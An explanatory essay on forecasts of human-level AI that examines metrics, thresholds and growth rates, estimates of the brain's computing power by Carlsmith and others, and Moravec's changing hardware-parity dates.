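# Why forecasts of human-level AI by a fixed year are hard to ground in a metric

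## What a forecast with a date has to specify

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will match people across a broad range of mental work. Researchers have published them since the field began in the 1950s. Some are extrapolated from the growth of computing power, and others come from polls of experts. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasts in 2016 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, noted a cluster around 2040 to 2050. Several forecasts made before and since also fall near 2050, but they predict different events.

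Four forecasts made between 1999 and 2026 show how much the predicted events differ. In 1999 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected that by 2050 robots with computers carrying out 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 100 highly cited AI scientists for the year by which they saw an even chance of machines that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answer among the 29 who replied was 2050. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modelled when someone could afford the computation to train an AI system that would transform the economy. Her median was 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's review of her report. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update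 Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the year when most members of an expert panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, assuming they come to agree before 2100.

The forecast years are within two years of each other, but the events themselves could happen decades apart. Engineers could build a computer as fast as Moravec's long before anyone wrote a program that thinks, and an AI system could speed up the economy while a panel still argued over whether to call it AGI.

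### The parts of a dated forecast

To calculate a year, a forecaster picks a quantity that grows, sets a threshold (the value at which the event is expected to happen), looks up the present value and estimates the growth rate. The usual quantity is computing power. Muehlhauser describes the common method as estimating how much computation the human brain does, then extending the trend in computing power until computers can match the brain at a reasonable price.

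Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second, so it differs from FLOP as speed differs from distance. Forecasts use FLOP for the total computation needed to train an AI system, which means adjusting it on many examples until it performs well, and FLOP/s for the rate of computation needed to run the finished system. Because the numbers are so large, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a difference of three orders of magnitude is a factor of a thousand.

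A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year, and its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a research institute's dashboard on the inputs to AI, puts the growth in training compute (the total FLOP used to train one system) at fivefold a year for the leading language models. That rate is equivalent to a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

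A quantity that starts at its present value and multiplies by a fixed factor each year will, after T years, equal the present value times that factor to the power T. Setting this equal to the threshold and taking logarithms gives the waiting time:

```
years to threshold = log(threshold / present value) / log(yearly growth factor)
```

With logarithms to base ten, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude still to go and the denominator is the number covered each year. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a forecaster sets the threshold at 10^30 FLOP, chosen here only as a round number, the ratio of the threshold to that run is 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the wait from the date of that run is 4.7 years. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate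 is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives a wait of 4.2 to 5.5 years.

That range is narrow because the example treats the threshold as certain. Suppose the true threshold is a thousand times higher. If the quantity doubles every two years, the forecast is about 20 years too early, because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. If the quantity grows tenfold a year, the forecast is 3 years too early, and at Epoch AI's fivefold a year, it is a little over 4 years too early. An error of the same factor in the present value shifts the date by as many years, because the formula uses only the ratio of the threshold to the present value.

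An error in the assumed growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally, so it matters more the further off the threshold is, whereas an error in the threshold itself shifts the date by a fixed number of years. Cotra's forecast expected effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the measured figure at 10.7-fold. If the threshold is ten orders of magnitude away, the wait is 18 years at the slower rate and just under 10 at the faster one. If it is twenty orders of magnitude away, the two waits differ by about 17 years.

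In practice, all the inputs are uncertain at once. *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, uses this same formula to estimate when machines would perform as many computations per second as a human brain at a similar cost. It puts the threshold between 4 billion and 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar, the hardware of 2017 between 0.3 billion and 30 billion, and the yearly growth factor between 1.16 and 1.78. The resulting wait ranges from −14 to 41 years, where a negative number means that machines had already crossed the threshold. Both ends of that range use the slow growth factor. With the fast one, the 41 years fall to between 10 and 11. AI Impacts warns that the width of the range does not mean much in itself, because the input intervals were loose.

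### Four tests of a metric

The formula will turn any growing number into a year. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an invented Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. Because the moon travels through space, he uses its diameter as the threshold for ship length. In 1858 the largest ship is about 200 metres long, and he estimates that the length of ships doubles every 18 years. He takes the moon's diameter to be 350,000 metres, so ships have to grow 1,750-fold. That takes 10.8 doublings, which puts the first spaceships in 2052. The blog's author admits to fudging the numbers to get that date, and the diameter is too small by a factor of ten. Correcting it moves the date to about 2112 but does not make the forecast any better.

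The scientist's arithmetic is sound and his quantity is easy to measure, so the fault must lie elsewhere. Four tests help to locate it, for ships and for AI:

1. People can measure the quantity now.
2. The human level has a place on the same scale.
3. The quantity grows by a trend that others can check.
4. Reaching the threshold brings about the event that people care about.

A quantity that meets the first two conditions can serve as the metric for a forecast of human-level AI. The other two conditions determine whether that metric can be used to predict a date.

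Computing power is much easier to measure than the general ability of AI systems. Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this was why she anchored her forecast in biology instead of drawing a line through what AI could do fifty years ago, twenty years ago and today. Nobody agreed on what the vertical axis of such a chart should be. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away, and others, looking at the same systems, argue that researchers had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language and needed only a couple of years to put them together. She complained that each forecaster chose one axis and then reported far too much confidence in the result.

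The human level is hard to place on a scale of computing power. An engineer can measure a chip's FLOP/s by running a test program on it, but no one can do this with a brain. Muehlhauser found that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. Cotra's threshold was even further from direct measurement. It was the FLOP needed to train a system that would transform the economy, and her estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. A quantity that doubles every two years takes 146 years to grow by that much, and one that grows fivefold a year takes 31.

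Thresholds stated in words have the same problem, though it is harder to see. Muehlhauser proposed that a machine should count as high-level machine intelligence if it could do 95% of occupations as well as the median worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. The definition of AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel is stricter about skill and limits the cost to five times that of human labour. The first cost limit is 2,000 times the second. If the cost of running such a machine halved every two years, this difference alone would put the dates for the two thresholds about 22 years apart.

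A trend depends heavily on the years used to measure it. The two growth factors in the AI Impacts calculation come from the same history of hardware prices, but a tenfold fall in price took 10 to 16 years at the pace just before 2017 and four years over the longer run. The formula doesn't determine which factor to extrapolate to 2050, so the forecaster has to choose. An explicit growth rate, even a wrong one, has an advantage over a bare date because others can test it early. Five years of data were enough to show that Cotra's 3.6-fold growth rate was too low, long before 2052.

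The Victorian scientist's quantity fails most plainly on the link between the threshold and the event, since making a ship longer does not make it fly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, raised the same objection to Cotra's method with an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers can measure power consumption precisely, and the human value is known, but supplying a computer with 20 watts does not produce a mind. Yudkowsky saw no better reason to expect a mind when a computer matches the brain in operations per second.

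Computing power is a better metric for such a forecast than electricity supply. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective credits much of the improvement in AI since 2020 to increases in computing power, and no one could say the same of electricity supply alone. But reaching a particular amount of computing power doesn't guarantee human-level AI. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report, her colleague Karnofsky says a developer would also need researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters. Cotra told Filan that she used the date when the computation becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI arrives. She thought it could arrive later if there wasn't enough data, or sooner if a collection of specialised systems did the job first.

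### Hardware, software, capability and effects

Some of the confusion between forecasts goes away once each one specifies whether it is about hardware or software. Hardware forecasts are about how many operations a machine does per second and at what price, while software forecasts are about how well programs use those operations. AI Impacts calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any behaviour that a human can produce. Hardware and software can make up for each other, so people may get human-level AI from an inefficient program on a very large computer, or from a very good program on a modest one. Human-level AI may therefore arrive before or after the date forecast for brain-sized hardware.

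Capability is what a machine can do, regardless of how it works. Muehlhauser thought capability was easier to forecast over long periods than the technical route to it, because customers pay for the result and rarely care how engineers reach it. Cotra instead defined transformative AI by its effects on the world, as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years rather than every twenty-five. She thought a system somewhat less capable than a human overall could do this, in which case the effects would come before human-level capability. They could also come after it if adoption is slow.

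The 2026 panel answered separate questions about AI's capability and its effects. Its experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture by 2040. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement on AGI before 2100 and, if it came, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, which together imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. Averages and medians are not exactly comparable, but the experts evidently did not regard AGI and an impact of that size as the same event.

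| Forecast | What it is about | Quantity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | Hardware, with capability expected to follow | Instructions per second | 100 trillion per second |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited group | Capability | None | Most professions, as well as a typical human |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effects, by way of hardware and software | FLOP that a developer can afford for one training run | FLOP needed to train a transformative system |
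| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Capability, as a panel judges it | None | Over half the panel agrees that AGI exists |

The two surveys have no entry under quantity. Their respondents named a year directly, without stating any present value or growth rate they had in mind. Muehlhauser found that this was typical, and that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to identify the disputed number. In conversation, he could sometimes change a person's mind about part of their reasoning, such as what to learn from past failed forecasts, but their date would hardly change. He suspected that those parts of the reasoning had never determined the date, and acknowledged that the same might be true of his own forecast.

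## What it means for a computer to match the brain

A forecast that uses computing power as its metric needs a figure for the human brain in FLOP/s. For his Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about that figure. Cotra drew on the report for her forecast. Carlsmith thinks the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" is ill-posed as it stands, because it could mean several things with different numbers.

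One analogy compares the brain to a steel bridge. Suppose someone asks how many bricks are equivalent to the bridge. People can build bridges out of bricks, but the question has no answer until the person says what they want to know. They might want the fewest bricks that would carry the same traffic, or the number needed to copy the steel structure piece by piece, and these could differ a lot. Similarly, a computer might perform the same tasks as the brain, but that doesn't mean the brain performs them by adding and multiplying floating-point numbers.

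### Four senses of "equivalent"

Matching the brain most naturally means having the FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by whatever method. Carlsmith finds some support for reading Moravec's forecasts this way. Studying the brain doesn't reveal how many FLOP/s that takes, because the brain is only one system that performs these tasks, and others may need far less computation. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in their head uses a great deal of neural activity to do what a computer does in a single operation. Finding the minimum would require a theory of the most efficient way to do every task, which nobody has.

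A forecaster could add the condition that the computer must work in a brain-like way. The brain then becomes direct evidence, but someone has to decide how closely the computer must resemble it. A program could copy the average activity of groups of neurons, every neuron, or every molecule, and these require enormously different amounts of computing power. Carlsmith finds it difficult to choose a condition that isn't arbitrary and still gives a single figure for the computing power needed. If the forecaster loosens the condition until only the results matter, it no longer restricts how the computer works.

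Another option is to count only systems that engineers could find. The most efficient possible program is no use if no research effort or training process would ever produce it. This meaning is probably the most relevant to forecasting dates, but it depends on most of what the forecaster was trying to work out, namely which programs people can find and by what methods.

Finally, people draw analogies between the brain and computers. A chip's rating in FLOP/s counts operations that its designers built it to perform. The brain has no such specification, so anyone who wants to rate it has to ask either what it can accomplish or how closely a machine must copy it, and both questions have the problems already described. Carlsmith thinks that analogies which avoid those two questions raise new ones.

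### Why "enough" differs from "required"

Carlsmith asked an easier question instead: how many FLOP/s would be enough, in principle and with the right software, to perform any cognitive task that the brain can? He defines a task by its inputs and outputs, so whether the computer is conscious doesn't matter. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. Another is reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, as well as an average reviewer does.

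It is easier to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain than to estimate the minimum required. If a bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge like it, but a better design might need only 50,000. In the same way, a working model of the brain that ran on 10^15 FLOP/s would prove that 10^15 is enough, but not that it is required, because a completely different program might need less.

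For some tasks, the brain may use little more computation than the minimum needed. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, expected that the brain performs at least some tasks with close to maximum efficiency while using most of its resources. If he is right, facts about the brain are better evidence of that minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

A dated forecast may rely on an estimate of how much computing power is enough for human-level AI. If computers pass that estimate and human-level AI doesn't follow, something other than hardware held it back, provided that the estimate was sound. The estimate isn't a minimum, so the arrival of human-level AI on a smaller computer would not make it wrong.

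### Counting neurons and synapses

Most published estimates count signals between brain cells. Neurons are cells that send electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. The usual recipe multiplies four numbers:

```
operations per second = neurons
                      × synapses per neuron
                      × spikes per neuron per second
                      × operations per spike at a synapse
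```

Carlsmith's literature review includes three versions of it, by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Nick Bostrom, whose survey of AI scientists appeared much later.

| Estimate | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^10 | 10^3 | 10 | 1/64 | about 10^12 |
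| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^11 | 10^4 | 1 | 1 | about 10^15 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^11 | 5 × 10^3 | 100 | 5 | about 10^17 |

Freitas treats a spike at a synapse as one bit of information, then divides by 64 because the largest supercomputers of his day worked on 64-bit numbers. Bostrom gives each signal 5 bits and counts every bit as an operation. Before rounding, Freitas's inputs give 1.6 × 10^12 operations per second and Bostrom's give 2.5 × 10^17, about 160,000 times as many. Their neuron counts account for a factor of 10, their synapses per neuron for 5 and their firing rates for another 10. The remaining factor of 320 comes from how many operations they count for each spike at a synapse.

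Better measurements can narrow the estimates of the biological inputs. Anatomists now estimate that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and most estimates of its synapses fall between 10^14 and 10^15. The energy supply limits the firing rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, so Bostrom's figure of 100 looks far too high. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second. But these measurements don't determine how many operations are needed to model each spike, because that depends on what a model of the brain has to reproduce.

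Carlsmith calls his own version the mechanistic method and trusts it most. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out most of the cell's chemistry as long as it gets those signals right. At the low end, he allows one operation per spike at a synapse, to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end, he allows 100, to cover complications such as a signal's rise and fall over time. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

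The model also has to compute when each neuron fires. This takes between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how elaborate the equations are, so 10^11 neurons again require 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks several plausible models of learning fit into the same range, though he is less sure about learning. He expects other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread between cells, to matter for what the brain does without adding much to the total compute.

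The agreement between these ranges should carry little weight, because Carlsmith says he didn't analyse each part independently. He began with one operation per spike and saw that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover the other cases he had in mind.

### Estimates from a part, from energy and from communication

The functional method starts with the computing power a machine uses to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina. Carlsmith also tried it with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, by comparing it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that classifies images.

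One image-recognition network uses about 10^9 operations per image and is roughly as accurate as a person on a standard test. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. In his middle case, Carlsmith guesses that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also guesses that recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

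He admits he made these percentages up. The visual cortex does much more than name objects, and it isn't clear that a classifier can meaningfully be said to replace some share of it. He compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Neural networks that predict the output of cells in the retina give higher figures, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s when he scales them up to the whole brain. He treats these as weak evidence too, because researchers chose the size of the networks and haven't shown that the retina's job needs networks that large.

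The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy, which depends only on the temperature. The brain's 20 watts are 20 joules per second, and its temperature is about 310 kelvin. With k standing for Boltzmann's constant and T for the temperature, the calculation is:

```
energy per bit erased = k × T × ln 2
                      = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693
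                      ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

erasures per second   = 20 / (3 × 10^-21)
                      ≈ 7 × 10^21
```

In 2016 Anders Sandberg, who studies brain emulation, published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, more than twice as high. He used the same 20 watts but put the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half of what the formula gives at 310 kelvin. The formula gives his energy figure if the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301) replaces the natural logarithm (0.693), so it may be a slip. A factor of two hardly matters here, because estimates in this subject differ by many orders of magnitude.

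Ordinary computers erase bits as they calculate. If each operation erased one bit, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10^21 for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10^19 if the computer uses current designs for multiplication circuits.

None of these figures is a strict upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because a system can in theory do a lot of computing while erasing very little information. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors loses no information, since multiplying them gives the number back, but it can take a computer a huge number of operations. If the brain did much of its work this way, matching it might take more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests. Several of the experts Carlsmith asked, though not all, were confident that it would take far fewer than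 that limit. He deferred to them, and noted that their best arguments were about how much energy the brain's hardware gives off and didn't rely much on Landauer's principle.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. Processors sit idle if data reaches them too slowly, so a machine's communication capacity gives some indication of how much computing it can usefully do. Carlsmith's summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), describes two such estimates, neither of which he checked. Christiano loosely estimated that the brain communicates no better than a V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts got a higher figure using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer moves information through a network.

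Taking the four methods together, Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he found no consensus among experts. He also warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

In 2020, a V100 could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, could do 4 × 10^17. Existing machines had therefore already reached the estimates he found most plausible. He did not conclude that AI as capable as the brain was close, because someone still had to create the software, and training a system takes far more computation than running it.

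### How the level of detail decides the answer

Carlsmith's preferred range covers four orders of magnitude, but the published estimates are much further apart. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28. AI Impacts hasn't substantially reviewed the literature since 2015 and says that some of the estimates don't look credible. Taken at face value, the range covers 16 orders of magnitude, and a quantity that doubles every two years would take about 106 years to grow that much.

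Much of the disagreement is about how finely a model has to copy the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimated the cost of running a human brain at many levels of detail, including these:

| What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Activity of whole populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 |
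| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10^25 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

According to AI Impacts, participants in the workshop behind that report thought the levels at 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 were the most plausible. Even within this small group of specialists, the most plausible levels spanned seven orders of magnitude.

A more detailed model takes more compute to run, whether or not the extra detail is useful. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a chip whose real capacity is known. Someone who didn't understand the chip could apply the mechanistic method by counting its 20 billion transistors, multiplying by a billion clock ticks per second and allowing one operation per transistor per tick. Their estimate would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what the chip can do. Estimates that count synapses could be too high for the same reason. They could also be too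 low if the brain relies on something that happens below the level of the synapse. A model that left this out might not do the brain's tasks at any speed.

Neuroscientists can't yet tell how much of the brain's biological detail a computer would need to reproduce to match it. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate at will. The methods found interesting patterns but didn't explain how the chip processes information. Real brains are much harder to observe, so experts' views depend a lot on where they put the burden of proof. Carlsmith noticed that some start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a model can safely leave something out. With little evidence either way, each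 group tends to stay near its starting point.

The question was still open five years later. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows what level of biological detail is necessary. Emulation means reproducing the brain's internal workings as well as its outputs. This is a version of the brain-like sense of equivalence, and it requires more than Carlsmith's tasks do. The report quotes the 2008 range as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which excludes simulation at the level of single molecules.

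Two simplified cases give concrete figures. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its incoming signals while slowly leaking charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. This takes 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The more complex case divides each neuron into five connected compartments, calculates the flow of ions through the cell membrane, and includes synapses that grow stronger or weaker with recent use. The equations for a single compartment can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

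For models of this kind, they estimate that one modern graphics processor (GPU) has enough computing power for the brain of a roundworm or a fly, and that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but no larger than the biggest that AI companies have built, such as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 chips at the time and a theoretical capacity of over 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. They also cite a human-scale model that Lu and colleagues ran on 14,000 GPUs in 2024.

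This doesn't mean that hardware for a human mind already exists. Neither case includes the slow changes in synapses that store long-term memories, so the emulated brain couldn't form new ones. Both also leave out glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. A highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five.

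The roundworm *C. elegans* is a useful check because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce specific behaviours. If a single GPU has enough computing power to simulate the worm, the difficulty must be in knowing what to compute.

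Even at a fixed level of detail, the computing power required depends on how the program is written. A program that updates each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond, at one operation per update, needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. If it calculates only when a spike arrives, it needs 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's firing rates. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that such event-driven programs reduce the requirement by several orders of magnitude, although the reduction may be smaller in dense, highly active networks, and some neuron models are hard to adapt.

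### What FLOP/s leaves out

For all his figures, Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. A real computer may meet the FLOP/s estimate but have too little memory or move data too slowly. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so the program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

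For brains the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the connections between chips are now a tighter limit than arithmetic. Over the past two decades, peak FLOP/s has grown about 3-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read and write stored data, and 1.4-fold for bandwidth between chips. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 years in FLOP/s, 29 years in memory bandwidth and 41 years in bandwidth between chips.

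Memory capacity has also lagged behind processing power. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 but only 540 times the memory. A forecaster who tracks only FLOP/s may therefore announce that computers have matched the brain decades before they match it in the other resources the same model requires.

FLOP/s also doesn't measure the body's role. Brains receive constant input from the senses, send commands to muscles and respond to hormones. Carlsmith sets this aside by counting only the brain's share of any task. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much of the body an emulation would need. One side argues that learned movements are tuned to a particular person's limbs and muscles, and that mood and temperament depend on the body's chemistry, so the emulation would have to include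 that body in some detail. The other side points out that people can lose limbs or have organs replaced and keep their memories and personality, which suggests that a simple body would be enough if it gave the brain adequate feedback.

Much of this disagreement is about preserving a particular person, which human-level AI doesn't require. A machine doesn't need human limbs or hormones to write software as well as people do. But if the threshold includes physical work, the machine will also need sensors and a suitable body, however many FLOP/s it can perform.

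## How the hardware measure sets the year of parity

Hardware parity is the point at which a computer of a stated kind and price has as much computing power as a human brain. Published dates for it run from the 1980s to the 2080s and beyond. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about the brain's computing power, and much of the rest comes from the machine price forecasters assume and how fast they expect hardware to improve.

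### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec's best-known estimate starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand fairly well what the retina does, and roboticists have written programs that do something similar. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers or storing a result.

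About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one signals edges and movement in a small patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, which gives:

```
detections per second       = 1,000,000 patches × 10  = 10^7
instructions for the retina = 10^7 × 100              = 10^9    (1,000 MIPS)
instructions for the brain  = 10^9 × 100,000          = 10^14   (100 million MIPS)
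```

The factor of 100,000 is a rough ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's. Moravec describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which implies only that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he compared weights instead, counting only the 0.02 grams of the retina that process the image, and got a ratio of 75,000. He rounded the answer to 100 million MIPS both times.

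Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so he rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, which would explain why the two were evenly matched.

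This is a weak check, because the 1/30 comes only from the estimate it is supposed to support. If the brain's power were 10 billion MIPS, the same reasoning would give Kasparov an efficiency of 1/3,000, and nobody could have shown that to be wrong. At most, the match is evidence against estimates below 3 million MIPS. Deep Blue's rating also applied only to chess. Moravec put its general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS, which would match a single retina rather than a thirtieth of a brain.

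In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, an exchange opened by Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg questioned Moravec's choice of the retina as the basis for his estimate. The retina is a thin, highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing. Sandberg also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons. He put the retina at 10^8 neurons and the brain at 10^11 to 10^12, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, and concluded that Moravec's total might be ten or a hundred times too small. But that ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's total ten to a hundred times too large. Sandberg separately estimated 10 billion MIPS from signals between clusters of neurons in the cortex.

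Moravec defended volume as the measure, arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He admitted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain. He saw little use in counting switching events, because the same number of events can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

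### Thirty years of revisions

Moravec had once used both of the methods he was now rejecting. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his estimates had changed:

| Period | Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching events in the brain | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
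| End of the 1970s | The same | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories make | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec was just as optimistic about dates in the 1970s. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, a computer then common in AI laboratories, and at first found the machine 1.6 million times too slow. He put the general gap between computers and intelligent nervous systems at a factor of one million and thought engineers could close it in a decade. He noted that programs in interpreted Lisp, which is easier to write but slower to run, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines. In a 1978 version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines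 and Our Future*, he suggested human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade".

Accounts of Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast differ. In *Mind Children*, published that year, he expected 10^13 operations per second from a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and from a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The $10,000 computer in his 2004 account lies between the two. He repeated the 10^13 figure for the brain in *The Universal Robot* in 1991. *Mind Children* also refers to human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028, which some readers have taken as a date for intelligent machines. Others who went back to the text read it as a date for a personal computer with enough power.

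The two dates in *Mind Children* use the same threshold and the same hardware trend, but they are at least 20 years apart because one machine costs 10,000 times as much as the other.

Price also explains most of the change in Moravec's dates since 1974. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power by a factor of 100. He also lowered the assumed price of the machine from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of 3 million if "a few" means three. His 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that pace, the higher estimate delays parity by 10 years and the cheaper machine delays it by 32. Adding both to his original date of about 1984 gives 2026, close to the "about 2030" he eventually settled on.

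He lowered the price because he no longer expected anyone to pay for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme. In 1998 he asked why anyone would spend $20 million on an artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

Supercomputers reached the *Mind Children* threshold six years earlier than forecast and under budget. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, but no humanlike machine followed. Seegrid, which was building self-navigating vehicles at the time, used about a ten-thousandth of that computing power in each one.

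Moravec expected humanlike robots to arrive some time after the hardware became cheap. In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. A year later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he forecast a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and the article's subtitle gave 2050 for robots that would start to rival human intelligence. He expected four generations of robots, beginning with lizard-like machines of 5,000 MIPS in about 2010. Commercial success would pay for each improvement, and this gradual development may account for some of the extra time.

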